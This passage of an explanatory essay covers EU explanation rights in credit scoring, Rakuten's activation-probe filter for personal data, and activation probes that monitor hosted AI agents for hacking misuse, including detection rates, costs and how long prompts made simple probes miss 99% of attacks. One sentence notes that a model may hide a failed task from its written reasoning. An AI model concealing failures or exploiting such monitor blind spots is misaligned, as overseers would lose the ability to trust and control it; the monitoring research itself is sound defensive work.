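Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Under the amended *Article 113*, Articles 13, 14 and 26 will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. These include systems used for credit assessment, according to National Law Review. For high-risk systems inside other products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry.

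It is harder to say when Article 86 starts to apply. It belongs to a different chapter, which is not in the list of exceptions in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, so read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. A deployer that receives a request under Article 86 before December 2027 could argue that it has no high-risk system yet, and it is unclear whether that argument would succeed.

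Lenders have a further duty under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive. It applies whenever automated processing of personal data is "involved" in a credit assessment, even if an employee makes the decision.

| Rule | Who explains | Which decisions | What the person can learn | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation responsible for processing the data | Purely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied | May 2018 |
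| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | The logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | Those that use a high-risk system's output and have similarly serious effects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, on its wording |

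Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so Górski concludes that the directive governs credit scoring instead. Article 86 probably matters more to job applicants, because a person often makes the final hiring decision, and the GDPR right does not cover such decisions.

### Whether to make interpretability compulsory

European law requires companies to explain their decisions. A stricter law could require them to use readable models wherever these are accurate enough, as Rudin proposes, or to show how a model works inside before they use it.

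CK's case supports a legal duty to explain. She could contest the score only because the law had forced the company to disclose some information. The disclosure then exposed a contradiction that a test of the system's overall accuracy would have missed. Neither company had much financial reason to look for it. By refusing CK, the operator gave up at most €120 a year in revenue, and her loss did not appear in anyone's accounts. In the calculation of what inspection is worth, L covers only what a fault costs the firm, so a firm will buy less inspection than its customers would want. A legal penalty can make up some of the difference. Górski observes that organisations have much less motive to adopt rules on explanation when no law requires them, and cites a survey on AI tools in legal work in which effectiveness took priority over explanation.

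Opponents say that the science isn't ready. No bank could meet a legal duty with attribution graphs, which give satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts. A law requiring an account of the mechanism would in effect ban large neural networks from the decisions it covered, or encourage firms to file accounts that nobody could check. Supporters can answer that the European duty doesn't require such an account, because a company can already find out what would have changed a result. Some accept that a ban may be right in certain cases. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write that if a decision-maker cannot give people enough support to contest decisions, it may be questionable to automate those decisions at all. The objection is a good argument against a general duty to explain mechanisms, but a weak one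 against a duty to explain results.

Explanations may also be false. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that two nearly identical applicants can get very different explanations of the same prediction, and that post-hoc methods have no formal connection to the reasoning behind an output. It concludes that these methods cannot support a genuine challenge to a decision. That conclusion is too strong for counterfactual explanations. If a company tells CK that two years at her address would have been enough, anyone with access to the model can change that one entry and see whether the statement is true. Such a statement describes the result accurately, even though it leaves out the reasoning. Lists of influential factors are harder to verify, and the best safeguard for these is FinRegLab's advice to American lenders to test the method before relying on it. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI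 Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) offers some help in choosing a method, because it ranks them on whether their properties match what the act requires.

### What a one-sentence policy costs

Businesses also fear that explainable decisions will be worse. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Zhang, 2025) estimates how much profit a retailer would lose if it had to use a one-sentence rule to choose who gets a discount. The data came from an experiment in which a seller of durable goods mailed $10-off promotions to some of 176,961 households, chosen at random, and recorded sales in December 2003. Because recipients were chosen at random, Zhang could estimate the profit from any other way of choosing them.

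A sentence in Zhang's sense consists of a few conditions joined by "and" or "or", and it has to be the entire policy, with no hidden weights behind it. A computer searched for the most profitable one. With three conditions, the best rule was to mail customers who had been among the bigger Christmas spenders of the past two years but not among the bigger spring spenders, or who had been in the lower half during the previous year's holiday promotion. Zhang compared it with the best of several opaque methods, which used deep neural networks, and defined

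cost of explanation = profit from the best opaque policy − profit from the best sentence

Using the sentence instead of the neural network reduced profit by 23 cents per customer, or 7.5%. It still brought in 38 cents more per customer than mailing everyone, about 60% of the neural network's gain.

Zhang then asks whether a firm would comply. With ten million customers, the sentence would cost it $2.3 million a month. If a regulator fines such firms $20 million and catches one in ten, the expected penalty is $2 million, and a firm that cares only about money might take the risk. It would comply once its chance of a fine rose above 11.5%. But these sums depend on the period. A firm that ran the same promotion every month would lose $27.6 million a year by complying, and a 10% yearly chance of a $20 million fine would not come close to changing its decision. Paying a fine would not end the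 firm's duty to explain, however. Dun & Bradstreet faced an order to explain its score, and CK kept asking the courts to enforce that order.

The estimate is based on a stricter rule than Europe's. Zhang requires the explanation to be the whole policy, whereas the Court of Justice said that a company need not disclose its full algorithm and might satisfy the duty by describing how different data would have changed the result. Under that reading, the retailer could keep its neural network and tell a customer what would have earned her the discount. The cost to a firm like this would probably be closer to that of answering letters than to the estimate. The retailer may not owe her even that explanation, since a $10 coupon will seldom affect anyone as seriously as the GDPR requires.

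The 7.5% figure doesn't carry over to other uses either, since the readable pneumonia model lost no accuracy. Zhang does advise firms that want a readable policy to learn it directly from the data, because simplifying a finished opaque model into a sentence earns less. Firms could also use the method to produce the comparison that Rudin's weaker law would require them to report.

### What a refused customer can do with an explanation

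The most troubling objection is that companies will meet their transparency duties on paper while customers learn nothing useful, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction". A bank might tell an applicant that being 55 contributed 40% to his refusal, or that it would have said yes if he were 50. He can't become younger, though he might be able to use the explanation to support a discrimination claim. Engineers designed most explanation methods to help them improve models, and when Górski and a colleague showed lawyers the output of several methods, the lawyers were unsure what to make of it.

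Other legal and technical writers have similar doubts. *An Uninterpretable Right* describes rights to explanation as a reassuring but misleading response to a deep mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025) note that most research on explanation methods aims at technical measures of quality and pays little attention to what regulators require. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) says that few authors have worked out how an explanation is supposed to help someone contest a decision. It adds that when an employee has the final say, the person refused needs to know how the employee used the model's recommendation, which no analysis of the model can show.

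Górski proposes demanding a justification instead. A judge gives reasons, based on facts and law, that others can examine, and does not have to describe the brain activity behind the verdict. A bank should likewise set out the facts of the case, the rules it applied and the argument that connects them. Górski suggests that a language model could draft these texts, with a layer of logical rules to keep it accurate. This would give applicants something they could read and answer. But a persuasive justification may have little to do with the calculation that produced the refusal. A judge's reasons have to support the verdict by themselves, and an appeal court can overturn it if they do not. When a bank refuses someone because of a score, its decision rests only on how the score was calculated. If the bank wrote a better argument afterwards, it would be describing a procedure it had not applied,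 which the Vienna court suspected Dun & Bradstreet of doing.

Freiesleben and colleagues look at the problem mathematically. They assume that a lender approves an applicant with data x if

p̂(x) > τ

where p̂(x) is the model's estimate of the probability that she will repay and τ is the lender's threshold. The lender doesn't know the true probability for people with her data, p(x). Its decision is wrong by its own standards only if p̂(x) and p(x) lie on opposite sides of τ.

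Common explanation methods can't establish that a refusal was wrong. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would raise the applicant's chances. If she is right to find this absurd, the model must be making errors on some similar applications, but almost every model makes some errors. Suppose the lender requires a 0.70 probability of repayment, and the model estimates hers at 0.45 when it is really 0.55. The refusal is still correct, because both figures fall below the threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues prove versions of this result for three popular kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals, and they expect that mechanistic interpretability would not change their conclusion. An applicant who learned exactly how a network combined her age with her address would still have to show that it had put her on the wrong side of the threshold.

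They propose other evidence that could overturn a decision. One kind comes from training many equally good models that differ only in reasonable or arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers at the start of training. Suppose a scoring company trains 100 of them, and 70 refuse CK while 30 accept her. Whichever answer her data support, at least 30 models have it wrong, so a company that had picked one of the 100 at random would have had at least a 30% chance of misjudging her:

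P(wrong decision) ≥ min(share that accept, share that refuse)

The company could reply that most of the models lead to the same decision. But a result this close is a good reason to have a person look at the case. Only an organisation that can retrain the model can produce this evidence, so a phone operator would have to get it from its supplier.

Wrong data are a simpler ground for appeal. If the records confuse CK with someone of the same name, she needs to see her file and find out what the model would output with the correct entries. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to submit a limited number of altered inputs to see how the result changes. The company would only have to run its own model again, and it could hardly reject the new result without casting doubt on all its other decisions.

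An applicant may also have evidence that the model didn't use. CK could show several years of phone bills that she had paid on time. An employee would have to judge how much these bills should count, because the company would have no model to calculate it exactly. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more evidence cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision-maker weighs it properly, which is hard in practice.

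They say the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to all this, through its provisions on accurate data, explanation and the right to put one's side of the case. The Court of Justice has not gone that far, but it has confirmed that people are entitled to check whether the data about them are correct. The proposals would cost companies money. Each of the 100 models would have to meet the same standards of accuracy and fairness, repeated queries might reveal commercial secrets, and someone would have to read the phone bills. For a contract worth €10 a month, it may be cheapest to let an employee look at the bills and decide.

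## Rakuten's filter for personal data

Rakuten, the Japanese online retailer, began reading a model's activations because it needed a cheap way to find personal data in customers' messages. Customers write to its AI agents in Japanese and English, and a message about a late parcel may contain the sender's name, address, phone number or email address. Rakuten wanted to remove these details before sending the messages to the outside companies whose models process them.

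Rakuten built the filter with Goodfire, the interpretability company that Cammarata later joined. According to *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, a customer story on Goodfire's website, the two firms became partners in 2024, and Rakuten has since put the filter into service. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) gives the technical account. Its twelve authors all worked for Rakuten or Goodfire, and Goodfire sells the software they used, so the figures come from people with an interest in the result.

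The filter needed low running costs because Rakuten would use it on every message. It also needed very high recall, since a missed address would do more harm than an unnecessary deletion. Goodfire could not see real customers' messages or train the filter on them, so it used synthetic messages with invented personal details.

### From message to label

The filter runs a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, alongside the model that answers the customer. The filter splits each message into pieces of up to 128 tokens and passes them through Llama, which isn't used to generate text. For each token, it takes the activations at the end of layer 12, a list of 4,096 numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts these into 32,768 features, keeping the largest values and setting the rest to zero. A random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, then uses the features to label the token as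 a name, address, phone number, email or none of these.

Goodfire first trained the autoencoder to learn features from ordinary, unlabeled web text in English and Japanese. It then froze the autoencoder and trained the forest on the synthetic messages, in which Goodfire knew where every personal detail was. Llama's weights did not change.

### Ninety-six per cent

Goodfire reports the filter's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that are personal data.

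F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose some messages contain 100 personal details, and a filter flags 80 items, of which 60 are correct. Its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 score is about 67%.

The SAE probe scored 96%. Goodfire also used the same Llama model as an LLM judge, prompting it to find the personal data, and it scored 51%. Llama's activations evidently contain much information that its written answers leave out. But the probe had also learned from labelled examples what counts as personal data, while the judge had only its instructions. A judge may also recognise an address but be marked wrong for copying it inexactly. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, saw signs of this in GPT-4o, a much larger model, which did worse than a small specialised classifier on texts where the exact boundaries of each item mattered. Some of the 45-point gap between the two scores is therefore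 probably due to the probe's training and the judge's output format.

An F1 score of 96% also doesn't show how much personal data gets through. A filter with that score could flag only personal data but miss about one detail in thirteen (92% recall), or it could catch every detail but be wrong about roughly 8% of what it flags (92% precision). Rakuten would much prefer the second filter.

Larger judges were about as accurate as the probe, but GPT-5 Mini cost about 10 times as much (15 times, according to the customer story) and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times as much. Newer models have since replaced both, so the ratios would be different today. The probe is cheap because Llama is small and does not have to write an answer. A more basic drawback for Rakuten was that using an outside judge to check messages for home addresses would have meant sending those addresses to OpenAI or Anthropic.

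### The smaller model that did as well

Rakuten could also run an ordinary classifier on its own machines, and Goodfire tested one. Goodfire fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model considerably smaller than Llama, by training it further on the labelled messages until it could label tokens directly. This method does not use the model's internals.

Goodfire counted a detail as an exact match if the filter marked all of it and nothing else, and as a partial match if it marked at least half. A filter that hides a street name but leaves the flat number visible may get a partial match, but not an exact one. DeBERTa did as well as the SAE probe on exact matches and better on partial ones. Goodfire deserves credit for publishing this, because a smaller model did the job at least as well without anyone looking inside it.

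The result changes what the filter was worth, because the operating savings from looking inside a model depend on what the company would otherwise have used. Suppose an Opus judge would cost Rakuten $1 million a year. At a five-hundredth of the price, the probe would cost $2,000 and save $998,000. But if DeBERTa would do the same work for $500, the probe would cost Rakuten $1,500 a year more than DeBERTa.

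Goodfire accepts that some companies should fine-tune a small model instead. Its case for probes depends on whether a company will want to detect other things later. To make DeBERTa catch passport numbers as well, engineers would have to retrain it and check that it hadn't become worse at finding addresses, or run a second model. With probes, Llama has already computed the activations, so another classifier adds almost nothing to the running cost. To use invented prices, if Llama cost $10,000 a month to run and each fine-tuned model cost $1,000, probes would be cheaper from the eleventh task onwards. The Rakuten study covers only one task, so it doesn't show how many tasks a company would need for probes to be cheaper.

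### From invented customers to real ones

Goodfire tested the filters on synthetic messages like those in the training set, on a mixture that included messages written to look more like Rakuten's, and on real messages. The real messages varied more in format and length and contained the four types of personal data in different proportions. All the probes had trained on the same synthetic data, but the SAE probe did considerably better on real messages than probes on Llama's raw activations. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, did better than the simpler raw probes but worse than the SAE probe.

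A probe trained on synthetic data may learn to detect an AI's writing style. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to recognise spam from between one and ten real examples, then had GPT-4o mini write more. Doubling the examples this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones. At ten or twenty times the original number, performance fell, apparently because the probes had begun to fit the style of the generated messages.

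The SAE probe's success surprised Goodfire, because earlier research had mostly found that such probes didn't improve on ordinary methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 sets of labelled text to test whether researchers would get better results by adding SAE probes to a choice of five ordinary methods. Under normal conditions, the SAE probe looked best on 14 of the 113 sets, but choosing it slightly lowered the average score on new data. Adding SAE probes also brought no average improvement when examples were scarce, one class was much rarer than the other, or some labels were wrong.

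They also changed the test texts on eight tasks, where the SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One autoencoder feature identified English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. A company whose customers write in two languages would want to know about that gap.

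Ordinary probes also did better than SAE probes in Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent, where Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fine-tuning their autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations, for which the correct features are known, and found a mean F1 score of 0.974 for ordinary probes and about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. But at OpenAI, Tillman and Mossing found in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) that SAE probes beat ordinary ones when there was no computing power to spare for prompting the model about each passage.

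Some of the apparent wins for SAE probes came from comparing them with weak alternatives. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use a whole passage but restricted ordinary probes to its last token, the SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets. That fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also included attention probes, which can use the whole passage. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that promising results kept disappearing whenever they tried hard to find a strong alternative. This objection applies less to the Rakuten study, which tried several versions of attention probes.

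Goodfire offers four possible reasons for the difference. The change from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the changes in earlier tests. Its filter labels individual tokens, whereas the earlier studies classified whole prompts. Its autoencoder has only eight times as many features as Llama has activations at that layer, compared with 32 times in most earlier work. A larger autoencoder tends to split one concept into several narrow ones, so a probe might learn features for Tokyo addresses and miss addresses in Osaka. Many of the messages are also in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support.

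The last reason has the most direct support. On synthetic test data, SAE probes beat raw ones in Japanese and in the mixture of languages, but not in English alone. The autoencoder had trained on a large amount of Japanese text, which may have made up for some of Llama's weakness in Japanese. But the Japanese test also used a different version of Llama and a larger autoencoder, so language was not the only difference. SAE probes were also generally better when Goodfire deliberately corrupted some of the training labels, even in English.

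Rakuten's messages are private, so outsiders cannot test these explanations on them. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, the notes to a podcast with two Goodfire staff members, lists detecting personal data among the tasks on which classifiers trained on raw activations sometimes do better than SAE probes.

### Filters that anyone can download

A company starting today would have more choice. In April 2026 OpenAI released a free open-weight model for finding personal data. It has 1.5 billion weights and uses 50 million of them for each token (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, 2026), and it can run on a laptop. A full pass through Llama 3.1 8B uses about 160 times as many weights per token.

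Rakuten could not simply switch to it. OpenAI's researchers warn that the model may do worse on text in other languages and non-Latin scripts. Uppala did not test Japanese, but found that the model did much better on email addresses and phone numbers (average F1 scores of 0.78 and 0.76) than on postal addresses (0.49) and names (0.40), which vary more between cultures. In a hard test on names in general text, it scored 0.212 for languages in the Latin alphabet, 0.138 for Chinese and 0.027 for Ukrainian.

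A company that can label some examples may be better off training its own filter. XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model, outperformed OpenAI's filter after fine-tuning on about 100 labelled examples of customer support messages in French, German or Spanish. It needed about 500 for general English text and 1,000 for medical text. All of these examples were synthetic, so a model trained on them would still have to generalise to real messages, which the raw probes did poorly.

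Even simpler tools can filter out some personal data. *Introducing Rampart* (Groot and Coristine, 2026) describes a free filter from the US government's National Design Studio that runs in a web browser, so personal details never leave the user's device. Fixed rules catch social security and identity numbers, which have predictable formats, and a small language model looks for names and street addresses.

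Published scores are a poor guide to which filter to choose. *Opami founder says ‘your business is none of AI’s business’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Opami, a Lisbon start-up, launched a filter in December 2026 that missed 8.3% of the private details on the company's own benchmark, while OpenAI's filter missed 63.9% on the same documents. In Uppala's tests, OpenAI's filter missed between 15% and 30% on most sets of personal data. The two tests used different documents, languages and definitions of a private detail. Opami's founder, Greg Stoos, built the company's benchmark and ran every test on it himself, though he has since published the data so that others can repeat the tests. He suggests asking about any privacy tool, "how much does it miss, on which documents, and who measured it?" Rakuten can answer the second part better than most, because its filter was tested on its own customers'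 messages. To compare that filter with the newer ones, Rakuten would need to run them on the same messages.

### Use without understanding

Goodfire's researchers write that the features the SAE probe uses seemed very interpretable in their first investigations, but did not publish those results. Readers therefore cannot tell which of the 32,768 features the forest relies on or what they respond to. The forest is no easier to follow than the FCA economists' mortgage model, which also combined many decision trees. Rakuten was still able to deploy the filter because it could measure how well the filter worked.

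Reading the features might have helped in one respect, by revealing flaws in Goodfire's synthetic messages before the filter processed any real ones. When Smith and colleagues examined the features that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones, they found one that responded to question marks. All the questions in their data were harmless and all the harmful requests were instructions, so a probe could score well by using punctuation. They corrected the data. Goodfire's messages could have had a similar flaw. If the invented customers often had stock names such as Taro Yamada, the Japanese equivalent of John Smith, the forest might have learned to recognise those names and little else.

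Other methods can also find such a fault. Kantamneni and colleagues used an autoencoder feature to discover that the AI-written texts in one of their datasets usually ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, looked at what it responded to most strongly, and reached the same conclusion. A test on real messages would have shown Rakuten that its filter was missing unusual names, though not necessarily why.

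The labels given to features can also mislead. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature automatically labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors" that responded to Italian subjects. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four leading sparse autoencoder designs on artificial data with known features. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. A classifier can work well with features that do not match the model's own concepts, so the filter's accuracy is weak evidence that its features match them.

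Named features may also leave out most of what a probe detects. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives an example in which an autoencoder's reconstruction kept only 26% of the signal that a probe was using. Removing 50 selected features changed 32.7% of the probe's decisions when it read the reconstruction, but only 2.1% when it read the original activations. Naming all 50 would therefore have explained very little of the probe's decisions. Rakuten's forest avoids this gap because it reads only the features. Rakuten did not need to establish what Llama does with them.

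Rakuten would learn little about its AI agents from even a complete explanation of the filter. The activations come from Llama, which only processes the messages, while other models answer the customers. If an agent gave someone bad advice about a refund, knowing how Llama represents postal addresses would not help explain why.

Rakuten therefore had a reason to use activations, but the study gives it little reason to pay for an explanation of them. DeBERTa's results suggest that even the reason to use activations is modest, unless the company adds many more tasks. Rakuten would have a better reason to understand the filter if it could have faults that testing would not reveal, but such faults are unlikely in a filter for personal data. If the filter misses an address, an employee with permission to read the message can find it there.

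DeBERTa can find a phone number as well as Llama can because both read the same message. Some properties of a model leave no such evidence in the text. If a model is hiding a failed task and its written reasoning doesn't mention it, a classifier that reads only the text may have nothing to find. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models and towards nearer-term uses, including monitoring. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

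## Monitoring agents on hosted open-weight models

Rakuten's filter reads the activations of a small model that runs beside the one answering customers. A company that hosts open-weight models can read the activations of the model that does the work, because it holds the weights and handles all the traffic. The host runs copies of these models on its own processors and charges customers to use them. It is neither the developer, since it did not train the models, nor the deployer, since it doesn't act on their outputs.

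Few businesses could run the largest open-weight models themselves. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). Without compression, it would need more than five terabytes of specialised memory. Businesses can instead rent large models from hosts such as Baseten, which offers many leading models, according to Hugging Face (2026). A business that rents K3 this way can see its internals only if the host provides access.

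### Who answers for a hosted agent

Suppose a customer uses a hosted agent to break into a hospital's network. If the model were closed, its developer would run the service and could watch for this. Moonshot can't see what happens when another company runs its open-weight model, and it can't recall the weights. Thinking Machines Lab, which has released its own open-weight models, accepts in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that releasing weights is irreversible and carries real risks of misuse.

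The hospital could sue the customer, but the customer may be anonymous or abroad. The host is easier to find and more likely to have money. Whether the host would have to pay damages depends on the country's law, and probably on what it knew or should have known about the attack. This uncertainty gives hosts a reason to monitor their traffic, though a host that ignored a warning from its monitor might do worse in court than one that had no monitor.

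Monitoring can also help a host win customers. Featherless, which hosts a large library of open-weight models, promotes guardrails and policy controls from the security company Averta as a way to make the models ready for business use.

A host still has less reason to prevent an attack than the victim does, because the host counts only its own losses. If a break-in did $1 million of harm and the host expected to pay a tenth of it, preventing the break-in would be worth $100,000 to the host. A law that made hosts fully liable would raise that to $1 million.

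A developer can reduce the risk for every host at once. In October 2026 Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3, and said it had removed hacking-related data from the model's training while keeping its general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). Moonshot pays for this work, which benefits the hosts. The original K3 is unchanged, and its hacking ability worried governments enough that British and American institutes assessed it jointly within days of its release in July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

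### What it costs to check a million exchanges

In October 2026 Goodfire began selling probes for hosted models through Baseten. The probes score the model's activations while an agent works and flag any score above a chosen threshold. The host or customer can then stop the agent, send the exchange to a slower and more careful reviewer, or keep a record.

TechCrunch reported the figures for Kimi K3 on 8 October. The probes cost $185 per million exchanges, compared with $5,420 for a cheap external monitor and about $200,000 for a premium one. An external monitor is a second language model that reads the text. The probes caught 93% of malicious hacking sessions, flagged 5.5% of harmless ones and added less than 2% to the model's running time. As at Rakuten, they cost little because the model already computes the activations they read.

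The 5.5% matters more than the 93%, because almost all customers are harmless. Suppose that 100 exchanges in a million are malicious. (This treats an exchange and a session as the same thing, although a session usually contains many exchanges.) The probe would flag

0.93 × 100 = 93 malicious exchanges

0.055 × 999,900 ≈ 55,000 harmless exchanges

so only about one flag in 590 would be real. If the host cut off every flagged customer, it would interrupt 55,000 innocent ones to stop 93 attackers. A person who spent two minutes on each flag would need about 1,800 hours, roughly a working year.

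The premium monitor could do the review instead. It costs $200,000 per million exchanges, or $0.20 each, so the total would be

$185 + 55,093 × $0.20 ≈ $11,200

That is about an eighteenth of the cost of using the premium monitor on everything, but twice the cost of the cheap monitor alone. The second comparison is unfair because it omits the cost of reviewing the cheap monitor's flags. If the cheap monitor flagged more than about 2.9% of exchanges, reviewing them would bring its total cost above $11,200.

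Using the premium monitor on everything might also catch some of the seven attacks that the probe missed. If it caught all seven, the host would have paid an extra $189,000, or about $27,000 per attack. That would be worth it if a missed attack cost the host $1 million, but not if it cost $5,000.

The simplification about sessions has little effect on the cost of review. If each session contained 20 exchanges, a million exchanges would make 50,000 sessions, and the probe would flag about 2,750 of them. Having a reviewer read all 20 exchanges would cost $4 per flagged session, or $11,000 in all.

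### Ordinary customers and security professionals

A false-positive rate depends on whose sessions the host checks. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a similar probe at Reflection AI, which develops the language model Beam. The paper's figures are independent of Goodfire's, though, like Goodfire, Reflection AI was evaluating its own product.

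The simplest probes score each token's activations separately. Reflection's probe also keeps a running summary of the session, u, which it updates at every token t:

uₜ = update(uₜ₋₁, hₜ)

pₜ = σ(w · uₜ + b)

Here hₜ is the list of 5,120 activations at one layer of Beam, and pₜ is the estimated chance of harm. The summary helps because the same command can be routine in one session and destructive in another. In one simulated session, a user described a job as "billing offboarding" and then told the agent to overwrite a company's payment ledger with random data. The probe flagged the request and the agent's attempt to carry it out, but Kimi K3, which the researchers had prompted to act as a text monitor, flagged neither.

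Alfano and colleagues divided sessions into passages, each containing one request, action or explanation. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and the K3 monitor caught 72.7%, but the probe also flagged more of the harmless passages (10.8% compared with 7.2%). The two performed almost equally on whole sessions. The probe caught 94.1% of harmful sessions and flagged 5.4% of harmless ones, while K3 caught 92.6% and flagged 5.9%. A host choosing which sessions to review would therefore gain little accuracy from the probe. The probe's advantages are that it costs less and can find the harmful part of a session. It was trained on about a million labelled passages, while K3, like the LLM judge in the Rakuten study, had only a prompt.

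The researchers had set the probe's threshold so that it would flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions. At that threshold, it flagged 18 of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions (0.56%), while the K3 monitor flagged one. At a stricter threshold, the probe flagged only three ordinary sessions, but the share of harmful sessions it caught in the main test fell to 80.2%.

These rates greatly affect the bill. The table applies them to the same million exchanges, using Goodfire's price for the probe and assuming that every flag gets premium review.

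| Error rates used | Harmless exchanges flagged | Attacks caught, out of 100 | Flags to review | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's probe | 5.5% | 93 | 55,100 | $11,200 |
| Reflection's probe, ordinary coding | 0.56% | 94 | 5,700 | $1,320 |
| Reflection's probe, stricter threshold | 0.09% | 80 | 980 | $380 |

The probe with premium review costs less than the cheap monitor alone if the probe flags fewer than about 2.6% of harmless exchanges. A host whose customers mostly build websites might well be below that rate, but one that serves security companies probably would not be, because testing a client's defences looks a lot like attacking them. Reflection's probe flagged 6.9% of harmless sessions in the part of its test set taken from real deployments. A host can measure its own rate by running a probe for a week without acting on the flags and having somebody check a sample.

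### Processors and training data

Reading activations takes a little computing power from the model. Alfano and colleagues ran Beam on four processors and held back each token until the probe had scored it. When the probe shared one of the four, output fell by 4.8% with 64 people using the model at once, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. With a fifth processor for the probe alone, output fell by only 0.6%. But the host would be paying for 25% more processors, so output per processor would fall by about a fifth. Unless the extra processor could serve several copies of the model, sharing would be cheaper.

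Training a probe also costs money. Reflection's probe has only 350,000 weights, compared with Beam's 501 billion, but the researchers trained it on more than 52,000 conversations, which an AI judge had divided into passages and labelled. Detection was still improving when they ran out of labelled passages. The probe works only on Beam and detects only hacking. A host with 30 models would need 30 probes for hacking, and another 30 if it also wanted to detect help with biological weapons. It could reuse much of the labelled text, but would have to run all of it through each new model to collect the activations. A text monitor can check any model's output as soon as someone writes the prompt.

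This favours a specialist supplier, which can spread the cost of training a K3 probe over every host that offers K3. It also favours probes for popular models, so a business that rents an obscure model may find that nobody sells a probe for it.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google develops, hosts and monitors Gemini, so it does not have to settle who pays for the monitoring. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes a user's prompt, to detect requests for help with hacking. The findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

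The researchers chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its error rates:

weighted error = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weight w was 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and only 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions, such as how hackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017. These weights apply to error rates, so their effect depends on how common attacks are. If 100 prompts in a million are attacks, raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point interrupts 10,000 more users, while raising the missed-attack rate by one point lets through one more attack. At that rate, one missed attack counts as much as 1,000 interruptions under Google's weights.

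Long prompts caused the worst failures. The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much, and then tested them on prompts containing whole collections of code, often more than 900,000 tokens long. A simple probe that averaged its scores over all the tokens missed 99% of the attacks in these prompts. If 100 suspicious tokens score 10 and 900,000 others score 0, the average is about 0.001, which is too close to zero for any threshold to be useful. The researchers' preferred probe takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which would be 10 in this example. It missed 3% of the attacks in the long prompts.

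*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compares it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge the same requests:

| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks developed over several messages missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Weighted error, all tests | 2.64% | 2.04% |

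The language model, Flash, was somewhat more accurate overall than the probe, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Using both gave the best results. The probe cleared prompts with low scores, flagged those with high scores, and passed the uncertain ones to Flash. When it passed on 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide. One version outperformed Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

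A host could copy this approach with Goodfire's probes. Sending 8% of a million exchanges to the premium monitor would cost $16,000, compared with $11,200 for reviewing every flag, but it would also cover exchanges that scored just below the threshold, where some of the seven missed attacks probably are.

### Agents that cheat on their tasks

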